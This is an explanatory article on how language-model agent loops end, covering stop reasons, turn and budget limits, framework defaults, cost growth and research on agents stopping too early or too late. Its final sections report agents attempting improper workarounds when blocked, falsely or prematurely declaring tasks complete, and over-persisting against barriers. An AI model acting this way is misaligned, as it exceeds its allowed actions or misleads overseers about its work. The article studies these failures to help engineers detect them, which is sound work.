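# How Chat Loops with Language-Model Agents End: Stopping Rules, User Control and Endless Agent-to-Agent Exchanges

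## How a chat loop runs and what makes it stop

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Each call produces one answer, and then the model stops. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and coding assistants such as Claude Code can hold a conversation only because an ordinary program, which engineers call the harness, sends the model messages, collects its answers and determines whether to call it again. If the harness also lets the model use tools (search a database, run a command, send an email) and act on the results, the whole system is an agent.

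A conversation with an agent is a loop, and something has to end it. When a person is at the keyboard, the loop ends when they stop typing. When an agent works for a long time without a person, its designer has to decide what will stop it. The problem is worse when the agent talks to another agent, because the other agent answers every message it gets.

### One call to the model

A model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation history with each request, and adds that they can write the earlier "assistant" messages themselves. The model has no record of its own to compare them with. OpenAI likewise calls each request "independent and stateless". Both companies can also store the history on their servers so developers don't have to resend it, but the model still works from the transcript each time.

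The transcript therefore grows with every message, and so does the cost of processing it. It can also outgrow the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one call. To avoid this, harnesses replace older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns in its guide to the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building on Claude Code's loop, that specific instructions from early in a conversation may not be kept in the summary. The lost instructions could include one about when to stop.

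Within a single call, the model produces its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This process has no natural end, so developers train chat models to produce a special token that marks the end of a message, and the software running the model stops when that token appears. A reply can also end when it reaches a length limit, or when the model calls a tool and must wait for the result.

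The harness has to check which of these happened. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven values for a field in every successful response. Besides the natural end, the length limit and the tool request, a reply can stop because the model wrote a phrase the developer had chosen as a stop sequence, the model declined to answer, or the context window filled up. The seventh value marks a pause. When Anthropic's servers run tools such as web search, they stop after 10 rounds by default, and the harness has to send the unfinished reply back for the model to continue.

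Even the natural end of a turn is a prediction from the text so far, so the layout of the transcript can trigger it by accident. Anthropic notes that if a developer adds user text after every tool result, Claude follows the pattern and ends its turn there, sometimes with an empty reply of two or three tokens. Sending Claude's finished reply back with nothing added does not restart it, so the developer has to add new input.

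### Two nested loops

A typical application has one loop inside another. Without error handling or limits, it looks like this:

```
history = [instructions]
while True:                            # outer loop: the conversation
    history.add(wait_for_user())       # the program blocks here
    while True:                        # inner loop: the agent's turn
        reply = call_model(history)
        history.add(reply)
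        if not reply.tool_calls:       # plain text: the turn is over
            break
        history.add(run_tools(reply.tool_calls))
    show(reply.text)
```

The inner loop is much the same across companies. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness queries the model, runs any tool the model calls, appends the output to the prompt and queries again, until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call. Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot command-line tool follow the same cycle. Each pass in the Copilot tool is exactly one call to the model, according to GitHub's *The agent loop*.

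The outer loop gets less attention because it is so simple. The Python edition of OpenAI's *Running agents* includes two sample chat programs, and in both the outer loop is a `while True` around a line that waits for keyboard input. Neither loop includes a way to exit, so the user has to interrupt the program. This is fine for a demonstration, since the program makes no calls to the model while it waits for input.

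Running the inner loop costs money, and in the sketch only the model can end it. Anthropic says that running without limits suits well-defined tasks but can take a long time on open-ended requests such as "improve this codebase". The sketch also treats any reply without a tool call as a finished turn, even one that the length limit cut off mid-sentence. Anthropic's short sample of a tool loop has the same flaw, although Anthropic tells developers on the same page to check the stop reason every time.

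Suppose a customer writes to a shop's agent asking for a refund on a lamp. The harness adds the message to the history and calls the model, which returns a call to the order-lookup tool. The harness runs the lookup, which returns two lamps bought a month apart. It adds that result to the history and calls the model again. The model returns a plain-text question about which lamp the customer means. Because this output contains no tool call, the inner loop breaks. The harness shows the question and the program goes back to `wait_for_user()`, where it may wait a minute or a week for a reply.

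When the customer answers, the harness resends the instructions, the first request, the lookup and its result, the question, and the answer. The model calls the refund tool, gets a confirmation, and tells the customer that the money is on its way. The program then waits for another message, which the customer will probably never send.

In that conversation the customer wrote two messages, the agent took two turns, and the harness called the model four times. A turn is one participant's complete contribution, however much work goes into it. A step is one call to the model, together with any tool calls it triggers. The industry uses "turn" for both. Anthropic's guide describes an agent that fixes failing tests: it runs the tests, reads two files, edits one and reruns the tests, then reports success. The guide counts this as four turns, but by the definitions above it is four steps in one turn.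 A `max_turns` setting of 2 would have stopped the agent before it edited anything. OpenAI's *Running agents* calls a whole run "one application-level turn", yet the `max_turns` setting in OpenAI's toolkit, like Anthropic's, counts passes through the inner loop. A developer who sets it to 3, expecting three exchanges with the user, gets at most three model calls before the harness raises an error.

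### A second agent in the user's place

Now change one line of the outer loop. Instead of waiting for a person, the harness hands the agent's last message to a second agent and adds whatever comes back:

```
    history.add(wait_for_user())                  # before
    history.add(run_turn(agent_b, reply.text))    # after
```

Here `run_turn` is the same inner loop, working on the second agent's own history, and the developer supplies the opening message. The program still works, but it no longer waits for a person. `wait_for_user()` could block for a week, whereas `run_turn` returns as soon as the second agent has finished, so the exchange goes as fast as the servers allow and costs money the whole time.

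The conversation also can't end through silence anymore. A human customer who has received a refund just doesn't write back, and the conversation ends without anyone having programmed an ending. A model's reply comes from a function call, which has to return something. The model can at most return an empty reply, and this loop would pass that on like any other message unless the developer had written a check for it.

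There is also no person to correct the exchange if it goes wrong. The customer knew which lamp was faulty, but a second agent standing in for the customer has only its instructions, its tools and the transcript. If none of those identifies the lamp, the agent can only report that the information is missing or make up an answer.

Replacing the user with a second agent is risky because it changes what a plain-text reply does. When an agent works by itself, a reply without a tool call stops the loop. Between two agents, the same reply starts the other agent's turn, so the outer loop of messages between them continues even though each agent's inner loop ends properly.

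Conversations of this kind became popular with AutoGen, an open-source framework from Microsoft Research and three universities. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes automatic replies as the default. An agent that receives a message generates a response and sends it back to the sender "unless a termination condition is satisfied". The framework also includes a user proxy agent, which stands in for the user. It passes on what a person types, if there is one, and otherwise runs any code the other agent has written and returns the output.

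Wu and colleagues wanted agents to talk because earlier work suggested that several agents together reason better and get more facts right, and because chat models can take in feedback. This partly answers the worry about correction. A proxy that runs the code will catch a bug, and may catch it sooner than a person would, but it can't settle the question of which lamp, because that information was never in the system.

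AutoGen's standard instructions told the assistant to end the exchange by replying "TERMINATE" once all tasks were complete. This is a completion signal, a sign from the model that it has finished. Developers could also cap the number of automatic replies in code. Microsoft's tutorial *Terminating Conversations Between Agents* shows how little else could stop a chat. Two GPT-4 agents, Cathy and Joe, play a pair of comedians, with human input switched off. Joe asks for a joke. They exchange four messages with `max_turns` at 2 and six with `max_turns` at 3, since the setting here counts rounds of one message from each side. The last joke in the longer run is no more of an ending than the last joke in the shorter one. In another run, Joe's opening message asks Cathy to tell a joke and then say "GOOD BYE", and Joe's settings end the chat when an incoming message contains those words. That chat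 stops after one joke because the developer had written the farewell into the request.

According to Wu and colleagues, AutoGen quickly became the leading open-source framework for agents, and they redesigned it in January 2025. Microsoft then moved it to maintenance mode, and VentureBeat reported that it would get bug fixes and security patches but no new features. Its successor is Agent Framework, which also absorbs Semantic Kernel, another Microsoft toolkit. Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 of Agent Framework on 3 April 2026 and urged AutoGen users to migrate.

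Two of the changes affect how loops end. First, AutoGen's later assistant agent ran a single round of tool calls unless the developer raised the setting. According to Microsoft's migration guide, the new agent keeps calling tools until it can give a final answer, with built-in protection against infinite loops. Second, developers can now specify in advance which agent passes work to which. In one of Microsoft's samples, a copywriter agent drafts a slogan and a reviewer agent comments on it. The exchange ends after these two contributions because no path leads from the reviewer back to the copywriter. The framework still offers group chat, so agents can also have open-ended conversations.

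Much confusion about endless loops comes from mixing up three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Where the next input comes from | What ends it if nobody sets a limit |
|---|---|---|
| A person with an agent | The person, whenever they choose to write | The person stops writing |
| An agent alone with tools | The results of the agent's own tool calls | The agent replies without calling a tool |
| An agent with an agent | The other agent, at once | No rule in the loop; it runs until something fails or runs out |

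An agent can also call another agent as a tool. This belongs in the middle row because the second agent does its task, returns one result and stops, with no conversation between the two.

Osmani's *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes a fashion among programmers for "replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent", and most of the replacements are simpler than a second agent. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) covers several of them. In a time-based loop, a timer sends the same prompt at intervals, such as every five minutes, until the work is complete or the user cancels the loop. In a goal-based loop, an evaluator model checks a condition set by the user whenever the agent tries to stop, and sends the agent back to work if the condition does not hold. Anthropic's example asks for a web page to score at least 90 on a quality test, and for the agent to stop after five tries. The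 evaluator only has to answer a yes-or-no question, and the limit on tries ends the loop even if the answer is still no. Cathy and Joe's conversation had no such condition or limit until somebody supplied a phrase or a number.

### Four senses of "ended"

"It ended" can mean four different things about the refund conversation, and harnesses go wrong when they take one for another.

The model stopped generating four times, ending a reply each time. Two of those replies were tool requests, made while the agent was still working. The end of a reply is the only ending that the model's interface reports directly, through the stop reason.

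Two turns ended, each when the agent wrote plain text and the harness gave control back to the customer. A reply can end without ending the turn, as with a tool request or the pause after 10 rounds of web search. The turn also stays open when the harness stops to ask a person to approve a tool call. OpenAI tells developers to treat that as a paused run and resume it from its saved state, because starting a new turn would make the turn counts and history inaccurate.

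The task ended only once, when the refund went through, and nothing in the loop detects this. Bolin writes that when a turn ends, the work is complete "from the agent's perspective", but also that the final message may be a follow-up question. After the question about the lamps, the work was plainly not complete. Anthropic's toolkit labels the result of each run, and developers are supposed to use the label to tell whether the task succeeded or hit a limit. But a run counts as finished as soon as the model produces output with no tool calls, so a question, an apology or a false report of success is treated the same as a completed task.

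The conversation ended when the customer left for good, but the program could not distinguish that from any other pause. GitHub's tool finishes processing a message with an event called `session.idle`, a fitting name because the user may still return. Had the customer closed the window on seeing the question about the lamps, the conversation would have ended with the task unfinished. A conversation can also continue after the task is finished, which happens easily between agents. Under AutoGen's automatic-reply rule, two agents that have finished their task keep answering each other until the exchange meets a termination condition that someone has written.

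## Choosing stopping conditions and setting their limits

A stopping condition is any rule that can end a loop. Microsoft's *Termination* describes eleven that come with the later versions of AutoGen. It tries some of them on two GPT-4o agents, a writer that produces a haiku about the weather in Paris and a critic that comments on it. Even on this trivial task, one chat stops too early and another too late.

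### What each condition catches and misses

The critic's instructions are to write "APPROVE" once the writer has dealt with its feedback, and the harness can search every message for that word. A completion signal like this makes the ending depend on the state of the work. In one run, the critic approved the first haiku and the chat ended after three of the ten messages the developer had allowed. The rule fails if the critic never writes the word, and it ends the chat too early if the critic writes "I can't APPROVE this yet". In a more reliable version, Microsoft gives the critic a tool named `approve` and ends the chat when the harness runs it, so merely mentioning the word has no effect.

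In a sample for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), the stop signal depends on two agents. A critic must reply with exactly "No major issues found." A second agent, which revises the draft, must then recognise that sentence and call a tool named `exit_loop`. If the critic adds a compliment, or the second agent edits the draft anyway, the loop continues. Google's *Loop template workflow agent* therefore also caps the loop at five rounds. The cap is useful even when the signal works, because an agent can announce success without having achieved it.

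Google's cap is a hard limit, which the harness enforces regardless of the model's output. The simplest hard limits count turns, steps or messages. They stop any loop that passes through the counter, but the count doesn't reflect progress on the task. Microsoft's first haiku chat had a limit of three messages, including the user's request, so it stopped after the critic had asked for a change but before the writer could make it. When Microsoft resumed the chat for three more messages, the writer revised the haiku, the critic approved it, and the writer used the last message to thank the critic and offer further help.

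The effect of a limit also depends on what it counts. In AG2, a framework descended from AutoGen, a limit of 2 can mean three things, according to *Ending a chat*. Two "turns" are two round trips, or four messages. Two "rounds" in a group chat are two messages. If the agent that opens the chat may send two automatic replies, the chat runs to six messages, because the opening message doesn't count as a reply and the other agent answers each time. Limiting steps also doesn't limit tool calls. *maxIterations*, from TanStack, a maker of open-source web libraries, warns that a single model call can request many tool calls in parallel, and recommends a separate check for developers who want to limit them.

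A budget in tokens or dollars can stop a run that has a few very large steps. It works poorly against cheap loops, because two agents exchanging one-line farewells could send hundreds of messages before they spent five dollars. The harness also needs usage figures to enforce the budget. AutoGen's token condition, for example, works only if the agents report their usage.

Timeouts are useful for stopping slow or stuck runs, provided the harness can act while it waits. AutoGen's group chats check their conditions only after an agent has responded, so a timeout there can't interrupt a tool call that never returns. A timeout is also a loose limit on a fast loop. The first haiku and its review took two model calls and 3.34 seconds. At that pace, the five-minute timeout in an example from *Agents*, the manual for the CrewAI agent framework, would allow about 180 calls.

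A harness can also check for repetition, for example by stopping an agent that makes the same tool call with the same arguments three times in a row. This catches a stuck agent long before a limit of 50 steps would. However, it also stops an agent that is correctly checking every minute whether a long job has finished, and it misses a loop whose wording changes each time. Where a task has a measure of progress, such as the number of failing tests, checking that measure avoids the wording problem. None of AutoGen's eleven conditions detects repetition or measures progress. The most general one runs a function that the developer writes, but the function receives only the messages since the last check and has to keep its own record of earlier ones. In Agent Framework, AutoGen's successor, the function receives the whole conversation, but Microsoft's sample uses it only to stop at four messages.

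A group chat can end when no agent is due to speak next. AG2 ends a chat when it can't determine the next agent, which suits a fixed procedure whose last agent has no one to pass work to. Chats in which agents take turns in a circle never end this way. Microsoft's sample for Agent Framework picks each speaker by dividing the round number by the number of participants and taking the remainder, so there is always a next speaker. The rule can also end a chat too soon. In AG2's default pattern, if the developer forgets to specify an agent's successor, the whole chat ends when that agent finishes.

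The remaining conditions depend on a person or another program. AutoGen lets outside code end a run, so a developer can connect a Stop button. AG2 ends a chat when the user types "exit", but only at a prompt asking for feedback. If the user types "please stop" there, AG2 treats it as feedback for the agent. The prompt never appears when human input is switched off, as it was for the comedians Cathy and Joe.

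### Why the harness should keep count

A developer could write "give up after five attempts" in the agent's instructions. The model may well comply, but it has to count the attempts from the transcript, and a summary of the transcript may omit both the instruction and some of the attempts. Anthropic recommends putting standing rules in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the harness adds to every request, but this doesn't preserve the count of attempts. The model also has no access to its own spending unless the harness passes on the usage figures returned with each response.

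If an agent keeps going because it has misjudged its own progress, a stopping rule that relies on the same judgement will probably fail too. A counter in the harness doesn't depend on that judgement, because nothing the agent writes in the conversation can change it.

A warning gives an agent time to write up its results before it reaches its limit. LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, lets Python code read how many steps remain in a run, so developers can build in this warning.

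Some developers put a second counter outside the harness in case the harness has a bug. LiteLLM makes a gateway, a server that passes requests from applications to the companies that run the models. In an example in its *Agent Iteration Budgets*, the gateway allows an agent 25 model calls and $5 per session. Once the agent exceeds the call limit, the gateway refuses further requests with the standard web error for "too many requests". But it recognises a session by an identifier that the caller sends, so a harness that creates a new identifier on each restart also gets a new allowance. The call counters expire after an hour by default.

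### Combining, checking and resetting conditions

AutoGen lets developers join conditions with OR, so that any one of them ends the run, or with AND, so that all of them must hold. Microsoft's example of OR stops the haiku chat at ten messages or at the critic's approval, whichever comes first. Joining the same two conditions with AND removes the upper limit on messages, even though it looks stricter. If the critic never approves, the chat can continue indefinitely.

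AND is useful for setting a minimum, as long as a hard limit stands outside it:

```
stop = (messages >= 4 and approved) or messages >= 30 or dollars >= 2.00
```

This rule ignores approval until the chat has reached four messages, which guards against a critic that approves everything immediately. It ends the chat at 30 messages or two dollars of spending, with or without approval.

A stopping condition takes effect only when the harness checks it, and frameworks check at different moments. AutoGen's group chats check once after each agent's response, however many tool calls the response involved. In AG2, an agent checks an incoming message before replying to it, so the developer has to attach the check for "DONE!" to the agent that receives the word, not the one that writes it. Anthropic's Agent SDK compares spending with the budget after each response arrives. The response that exceeds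 the budget therefore still completes, and a run can overshoot by the cost of that response plus whatever its subagents (helper agents that the main agent has started) spend before they stop. Anthropic advises developers to leave headroom for this.

AutoGen resets its stopping conditions after every run, so the haiku agents with a limit of three could produce three more messages when Microsoft resumed them. The reset clears the counter but not the agents' memory. When Microsoft later put the same two agents in a new team and gave them the same request, the first call had 467 input tokens, compared with 30 for the original first call.

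In Anthropic's toolkit, if a user's message is still waiting when the agent reaches its turn limit, the harness resets the turn count to zero and starts on that message. The dollar total, which counts toward the spending limit, carries over to later messages until a `/clear` command resets it. A program that automatically restarts the agent whenever it reaches a limit therefore has no overall limit unless something else counts the restarts.

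### Framework defaults

If the developer sets no limit, the default may be ten model calls or no limit at all. OpenAI's release notes for the JavaScript edition of its Agents SDK give a default of 10. Google's *Runtime Configuration* gives 500 for the ADK and advises against unlimited calls in production. LangGraph instead counts "super-steps", rounds in which every function with work to do runs, sometimes several in parallel. Its default has been 10,007 super-steps since version 1.1.4. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* lists "No limit" as the default for both turns and spending, but calls a budget a good default for production.

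Microsoft's Agent Framework leaves more to the developer. The framework's group chat became stable in both supported languages in July 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026). Developers can give a chat a stopping function, as in the four-message sample. Another sample, described by news.baeke.info (2026), caps the number of rounds.

| Toolkit | Maker | Default ceiling | On reaching a ceiling |
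|---|---|---|---|
| Agents SDK | OpenAI | 10 model calls per run | Error, or a fallback answer that the developer supplies |
| CrewAI | CrewAI | 20 iterations | The agent must give its best answer |
| ADK | Google | 500 model calls per run | Error |
| LangGraph | LangChain | 10,007 super-steps per run | Error |
| Claude Agent SDK | Anthropic | None | A result with an error label; the session can resume |
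| Agent Framework group chat | Microsoft | The developer supplies a condition or a cap on rounds | The chat ends |

An ordinary task could exceed the OpenAI toolkit's default of ten model calls, so many developers who use it will have to choose their own limit. LangGraph's default of 10,007 is more of a safeguard against programming mistakes. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* describes the typical mistake, in which two functions keep passing control to each other with no stopping condition. The default ends that loop, but only after 10,007 model calls if each function makes one. The same page suggests a "higher" limit of 1,000 for complex graphs, which is lower than the default.

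A default on the main loop may not apply to other loops in the program. In the ADK, the LoopAgent class, which repeats a group of agents, runs until one of them signals an exit or it reaches its maximum number of rounds, "if specified", according to Google's *Class LoopAgent*. The ceiling of 500 model calls would still stop that loop. In CrewAI, a developer can have the agent plan before it starts work. If the developer doesn't set a maximum number of attempts, the agent plans until it is ready.

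Stopping with an error at the limit is safe but wastes work the agent has already done. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi asked on LangChain's forum how to stop an agent before it hits the limit, because the error seemed to discard the partial response. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer reported on OpenAI's forum that the agent had apparently done some of the work, but neither its output nor the last tool result could be retrieved. Catching the error and trying one more round produced the same error.

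OpenAI lets developers replace the error with a controlled answer. In its sample, the user sees a message that the agent couldn't finish within the limit, with a request to narrow the task. This is more pleasant than a crash, but it doesn't recover any work. CrewAI instead produces an answer from whatever the agent has found so far. A forced answer can read just like a finished one, so the application ought to tell the user that the agent ran out of steps.

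The program can also ask a person whether to continue. Anthropic's error results include the cost so far and a session identifier that lets the program resume the work under a higher limit. By default, AG2 asks a person for input when an agent receives a termination message or reaches its cap on automatic replies, and the person can end the chat. If the developer has switched human input off, the chat ends immediately. Asking is a good choice when someone is there to answer, but an overnight job would wait until morning.

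### The cost of a growing history

A limit on steps is a poor guide to cost, because later steps cost more than early ones. Suppose every message is m tokens long, each call adds one message, and the harness resends the whole history each time. The first call reads m tokens, the second 2m, and the nth nm. Altogether, n calls read

m + 2m + … + nm = m · n(n + 1) / 2 tokens.

With m = 500, 20 calls read 105,000 tokens and 200 calls read 10,050,000, about 96 times as many for ten times the calls. The same growth begins in the haiku agents' first five calls, which read 30, 70, 181, 234 and 279 tokens. In total, these calls read 794 tokens and wrote 264.

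By the same formula, a budget of one million input tokens allows 62 calls with 500-token messages, and doubling the budget allows only 26 more. This helps to stop a loop that has gone wrong, because the budget runs out sooner than the early calls would suggest. But a budget based on the first 20 calls will be far too small for a long task that is going well.

Caching makes the repeated part cheaper. The provider keeps its processed version of text that appears unchanged at the start of successive requests, and charges less to read it again. Anthropic's toolkit does this automatically for content such as instructions and tool definitions. If the whole earlier history is in the cache, and a cached token costs a fraction c of the normal price, n calls cost the equivalent of

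m · (n + c · n(n − 1) / 2) tokens,

leaving aside any charge for storing the cache. Take c = 0.1 as an illustration. The 200 calls then cost as much as 1,095,000 ordinary tokens instead of 10,050,000. That is a large saving, but the cost still grows with the square of the number of calls, and cached text takes up just as much of the context window.

Shortening the history changes how token use grows. OpenAI's documentation includes a sample filter that keeps only the last five items before each model call. With 500-token messages, 200 calls would then read 495,000 tokens, and each additional call would add 2,500. However, the agent no longer sees anything older. Google's story-writing sample gives each agent only the current draft and the latest criticism, which works because the task requires nothing else. Summaries are a compromise. The history grows, shrinks when the harness summarises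 it, and grows again. Each summary takes an extra model call, but the number of tokens read per call stays within bounds.

Shortening the history also removes one way for a loop to end. A loop that resends everything eventually fills the context window and fails, which at least stops the spending. By default, CrewAI summarises the history when it gets too long and continues the task. If a developer turns this off, the agent stops with an error instead. An agent that summarises can run indefinitely at a steady cost, so it needs a hard limit more than one that doesn't.

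### Limits inside limits

When one loop runs inside another, their limits multiply. Suppose two agents get 12 turns each, and each turn may take up to 10 model calls. Both settings look modest, but together they allow

2 × 12 × 10 = 240 calls.

If a scheduler runs the whole exchange three times, perhaps because the first two runs ended in errors, the total rises to 720. No setting in the program contains that number, so a developer reading the settings one at a time could easily miss it.

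The bill can grow faster than the number of calls when each call rereads a shared history. If all 240 calls add 500-token messages to one history, they process about 14.5 million input tokens in total. If the second and third runs continue from that history instead of starting afresh, the 720 calls process about 130 million, nearly nine times as many for three times the calls.

In Agno's agent framework, one component limits a coordinating agent to 8 tool calls per run and each specialist agent to 24 per invocation. If the coordinator uses all 8 calls to invoke specialists, the specialists can make up to 192 tool calls between them.

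A hard limit works only if it covers everything that repeats. A limit of ten calls per turn doesn't cap the total if the number of turns is unlimited, and neither does a limit of 240 calls per run if the runs can restart forever. A developer who is willing to pay for 300 calls should set a ceiling of 300 on the whole job, including retries, and use smaller limits to catch a single bad turn early. Some toolkits make this easier. Anthropic's dollar budget includes spending by subagents, and once it runs out, the harness blocks new subagents and stops those running in the background. Google's ADK counts the model calls in each invocation and throws an exception above the limit. Neither helps if the program responds to reaching the limit by starting a new run with a new allowance, so the code that does the retrying has to count the retries.

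### Setting a limit from past runs

Narrative, a data company whose platform runs agents, considers a cap of three rounds sensible for trivial prompts and says that research with several stages often needs 8 to 15. These numbers are a starting point, and a developer can set a better limit by recording how many steps successful runs take. The average is of little use because the limit has to be high enough for the slowest of these runs, which may take several times as many steps as the typical one.

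Suppose the shop's refund agent handles 1,000 conversations, of which 980 end successfully and 20 would loop forever. Half of the successful ones finish within four model calls, 970 within 15, and all 980 within 30.

A limit of 15 calls stops the 20 loops but also cuts off ten customers who would have got their refunds. Raising the limit to 30 saves those ten refunds but lets 30 conversations continue past the fifteenth call. With 500-token messages, the model reads up to 172,500 more tokens in each conversation, or about 5.2 million in total and 520,000 per refund saved. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the price of tokens and the cost of having an employee finish a refund by hand. Raising the limit again, to 60, would save no more refunds and add 13.65 million tokens, all of them in loops.

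This calculation goes wrong if the records come from a system that already had a low limit. Under a cap of 10, no successful run can be longer than 10, so the cap will look generous. The developer should collect the first records under a loose limit, with a money budget as protection, and tighten the limit afterwards. The developer should also keep separate records for different kinds of task, because a limit that suits research would let a trivial request loop for far too long.

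A limit that is too low wastes the work done before the cut-off, and the user may have to start again. It can also leave actions half finished, such as three of five files edited, or a refund issued without a message to the customer. Sometimes the agent is only one step short. In Anthropic's example of the failing tests, a limit of three steps would let the agent repair the code, but the run would end in an error without a final response. Anthropic therefore tells developers to allow one extra step.

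The error raised when a run hits its limit doesn't show whether the limit was too low or the agent was stuck. Narrative advises examining the messages before raising the limit. More steps would help an agent that was still finding new information but would be wasted on one repeating the same search.

The records also go out of date. The OpenAI release that added the option to switch off the turn limit also changed the toolkit's default model from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 mini, and OpenAI warned that this could affect agents whose developers hadn't named a model. A different model may take more or fewer steps to handle the same refund, so developers need to measure again after such a change.

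## Deciding whether a task is finished or cannot be finished

A hard limit ends a loop whatever state the task is in. Ending it at the right moment requires judging whether the task is finished and, if not, whether more work could finish it. In most systems the agent judges this itself and ends the loop by writing a final message instead of calling another tool.

An agent can stop too early or too late. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a study of how agents fail, calls stopping before the output meets the requirements "premature termination" and carrying on after giving the final answer "termination miss". An agent can also carry on too long without an answer because something outside its control blocks the task. This is over-persistence when the agent's own evidence already shows that it can't succeed without outside help.

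| State of the task | If the agent stops | If the agent continues |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | Correct | Wasted steps, and a risk of spoiling the result |
| Unfinished, but the agent can make progress | Premature stop | Correct |
| Unfinished, and the agent needs outside help | Correct, if it reports the problem | Over-persistence |

Current agents make all three mistakes, and at least one model makes different ones on different tasks.

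### Carrying on after the task is done

Coding tasks make it easy to measure how long an agent keeps working after it has a correct solution, because researchers can run hidden tests on every version of its code. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) did this for five models on SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real software bugs. They saved the code after each step and tested it later, so the agent never saw the results. If the first correct version appears at step F and the agent stops at step S, the lag is S − F.

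On the Python tasks it solved, Qwen3-Coder, an open model, worked for a median of 16 steps after it had a correct fix, or 35% of the run. The newer commercial models spent at least as large a share of their runs this way. Claude Haiku 5.5 typically had a correct fix by step 9 and then worked for another 10 steps, 54% of the run. GPT-6 Luna's median was only 6 steps, but that was still 36% of the run.

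Agents spent about half to two thirds of the extra steps on checking, and most of the rest on reading more code. Some of this is sensible, since an agent that can't see the hidden tests has to find its own evidence that the fix works. But these late steps are also the most expensive, and in 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, depending on the model and benchmark, the agent later broke it and submitted code that failed.

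A practical stopping rule can use only information available to the agent, such as the results of its own tests. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used such information to study about 6,000 runs of eight open models. After its own tests first passed, Qwen3.6-27B ran another 18 commands, which accounted for 42% of the cost of such runs in one harness and 66% in another. In the first harness, the agent submitted exactly the code it had when its tests first passed in 80–87% of cases.

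Yang and colleagues tried a simple rule: stop when the same code has passed the agent's tests twice. In 386 new runs it saved 23% of the cost, while the share of tasks solved fell by 1.0 percentage point. They had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 2 points, and the data couldn't rule out a larger one. Their formula for the change in the share of tasks solved shows where a loss comes from:

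change = −r · u · δ

Here r is the share of runs that the rule stops, u is the share of those runs in which the agent would have changed the code afterwards, and δ is the share of those changes that would have turned a wrong answer into a right one, minus the share that would have done the reverse. Suppose the rule stops 80 runs out of 100. In 32 of those 80, the agent would have changed the code, fixing it in five cases and breaking it in two. Stopping then loses a net three solved tasks in every 100.

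A developer can read r and u from ordinary logs and needs hidden tests only for δ. The formula also explains why stopping after a pass lost 2.8 points in SWE-agent but only 0.3 in mini-SWE-agent. The model went on to change its code in 40% of the stopped runs in SWE-agent, compared with 10% in mini-SWE-agent. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more than they repaired, so stopping early improved the results.

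Yang and colleagues also tried prompting agents to stop and asking them whether they were done, but report both as negative results. They had more success fine-tuning an agent on its own runs, cut off at the second pass. The agent learned to stop by itself on new tasks, which cut costs by 30%. The share of tasks solved fell by 1.2 percentage points, though they consider the effect on quality uncertain.

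### Carrying on when the task is blocked

An agent wastes some money if it keeps testing a correct fix, but it could waste the whole budget if it can't write to the file it is supposed to fix. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, ImpasseBench, to measure how often this happens.

One study started with 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python projects and introduced twelve blockers into the environment. Six are persistent barriers, such as a read-only file system, which only someone outside can remove. Three prevent testing but still let the agent write a fix and report it as unverified. Two are temporary faults that clear on a retry. In the last, the reported bug doesn't exist. To handle both the temporary faults and the persistent barriers, an agent has to retry after an error but eventually give up.

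Eight models produced 19,371 runs, each limited to 80 steps. This was generous for these tasks, since 98.5% of the runs with no blocker or only a temporary fault finished within the limit.

For each blocker, Chen and colleagues listed the observations an agent would need to tell whether it was persistent or temporary. A program then found the first step at which the agent had made all of them. One error is often not enough. If a library is missing, the agent must also have tried to install it and failed. If the sandbox (the isolated computer the agent works on) stops responding, three calls in a row must fail, because the temporary version of that blocker clears after two. If the blocker is persistent, any further attempts after this step count as over-persistence.

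In 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help, the agent gathered enough evidence. In 33.5%, it used up all its steps, and all of those runs already contained the evidence. The evidence appeared at step 7.5 on average, and agents then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls.

Chen and colleagues repeated every run with an extra tool, `escalate_to_human`, which ends the run and files a report on the problem and the help needed. They told agents to use it for lasting infrastructure problems that the agents couldn't fix. In the 4,271 pairs of runs where the agent gathered enough evidence both with and without the tool, the share of runs that exhausted the budget fell from 34.0% without it to 6.7% with it. (The first figure is above 33.5% because it leaves out 73 pairs in which at least one run lacked the evidence.) Improper workarounds, which in these pairs appeared only after the agent had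 enough evidence, fell from 3.89% to 0.68% of runs.

The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Solved with no blocker | Reached the limit on persistent barriers | The same, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 40.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 48.8% | 12.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8% | 90.4% | 25.8% |
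| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9% | 87.1% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43.1% | 0.6% | 0% |

Coding skill doesn't explain the pattern. The weakest coder in the table almost never reached the limit, because the Qwen models tend to declare the task complete and mark the result as unverified. Even so, Qwen3-Coder 30B averaged 14.6 more calls after it had enough evidence.

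The tool didn't help agents diagnose the problem sooner. The evidence arrived at the same step on average with and without it, but calls after that point fell from 38.9 to 17.5 with the tool. Agents in the basic setup could already end honestly by marking their work unverified, but the tool and its instructions made asking for help an explicit and acceptable outcome. Because Chen and colleagues added the two together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

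Making it easier to stop also caused some premature stops. When the sandbox fault was temporary, the agent asked for help and handed in nothing in ten of the 816 runs with the tool, although the sandbox recovered after two failed calls. Nine of those ten runs used GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the two models that had never reached the limit.

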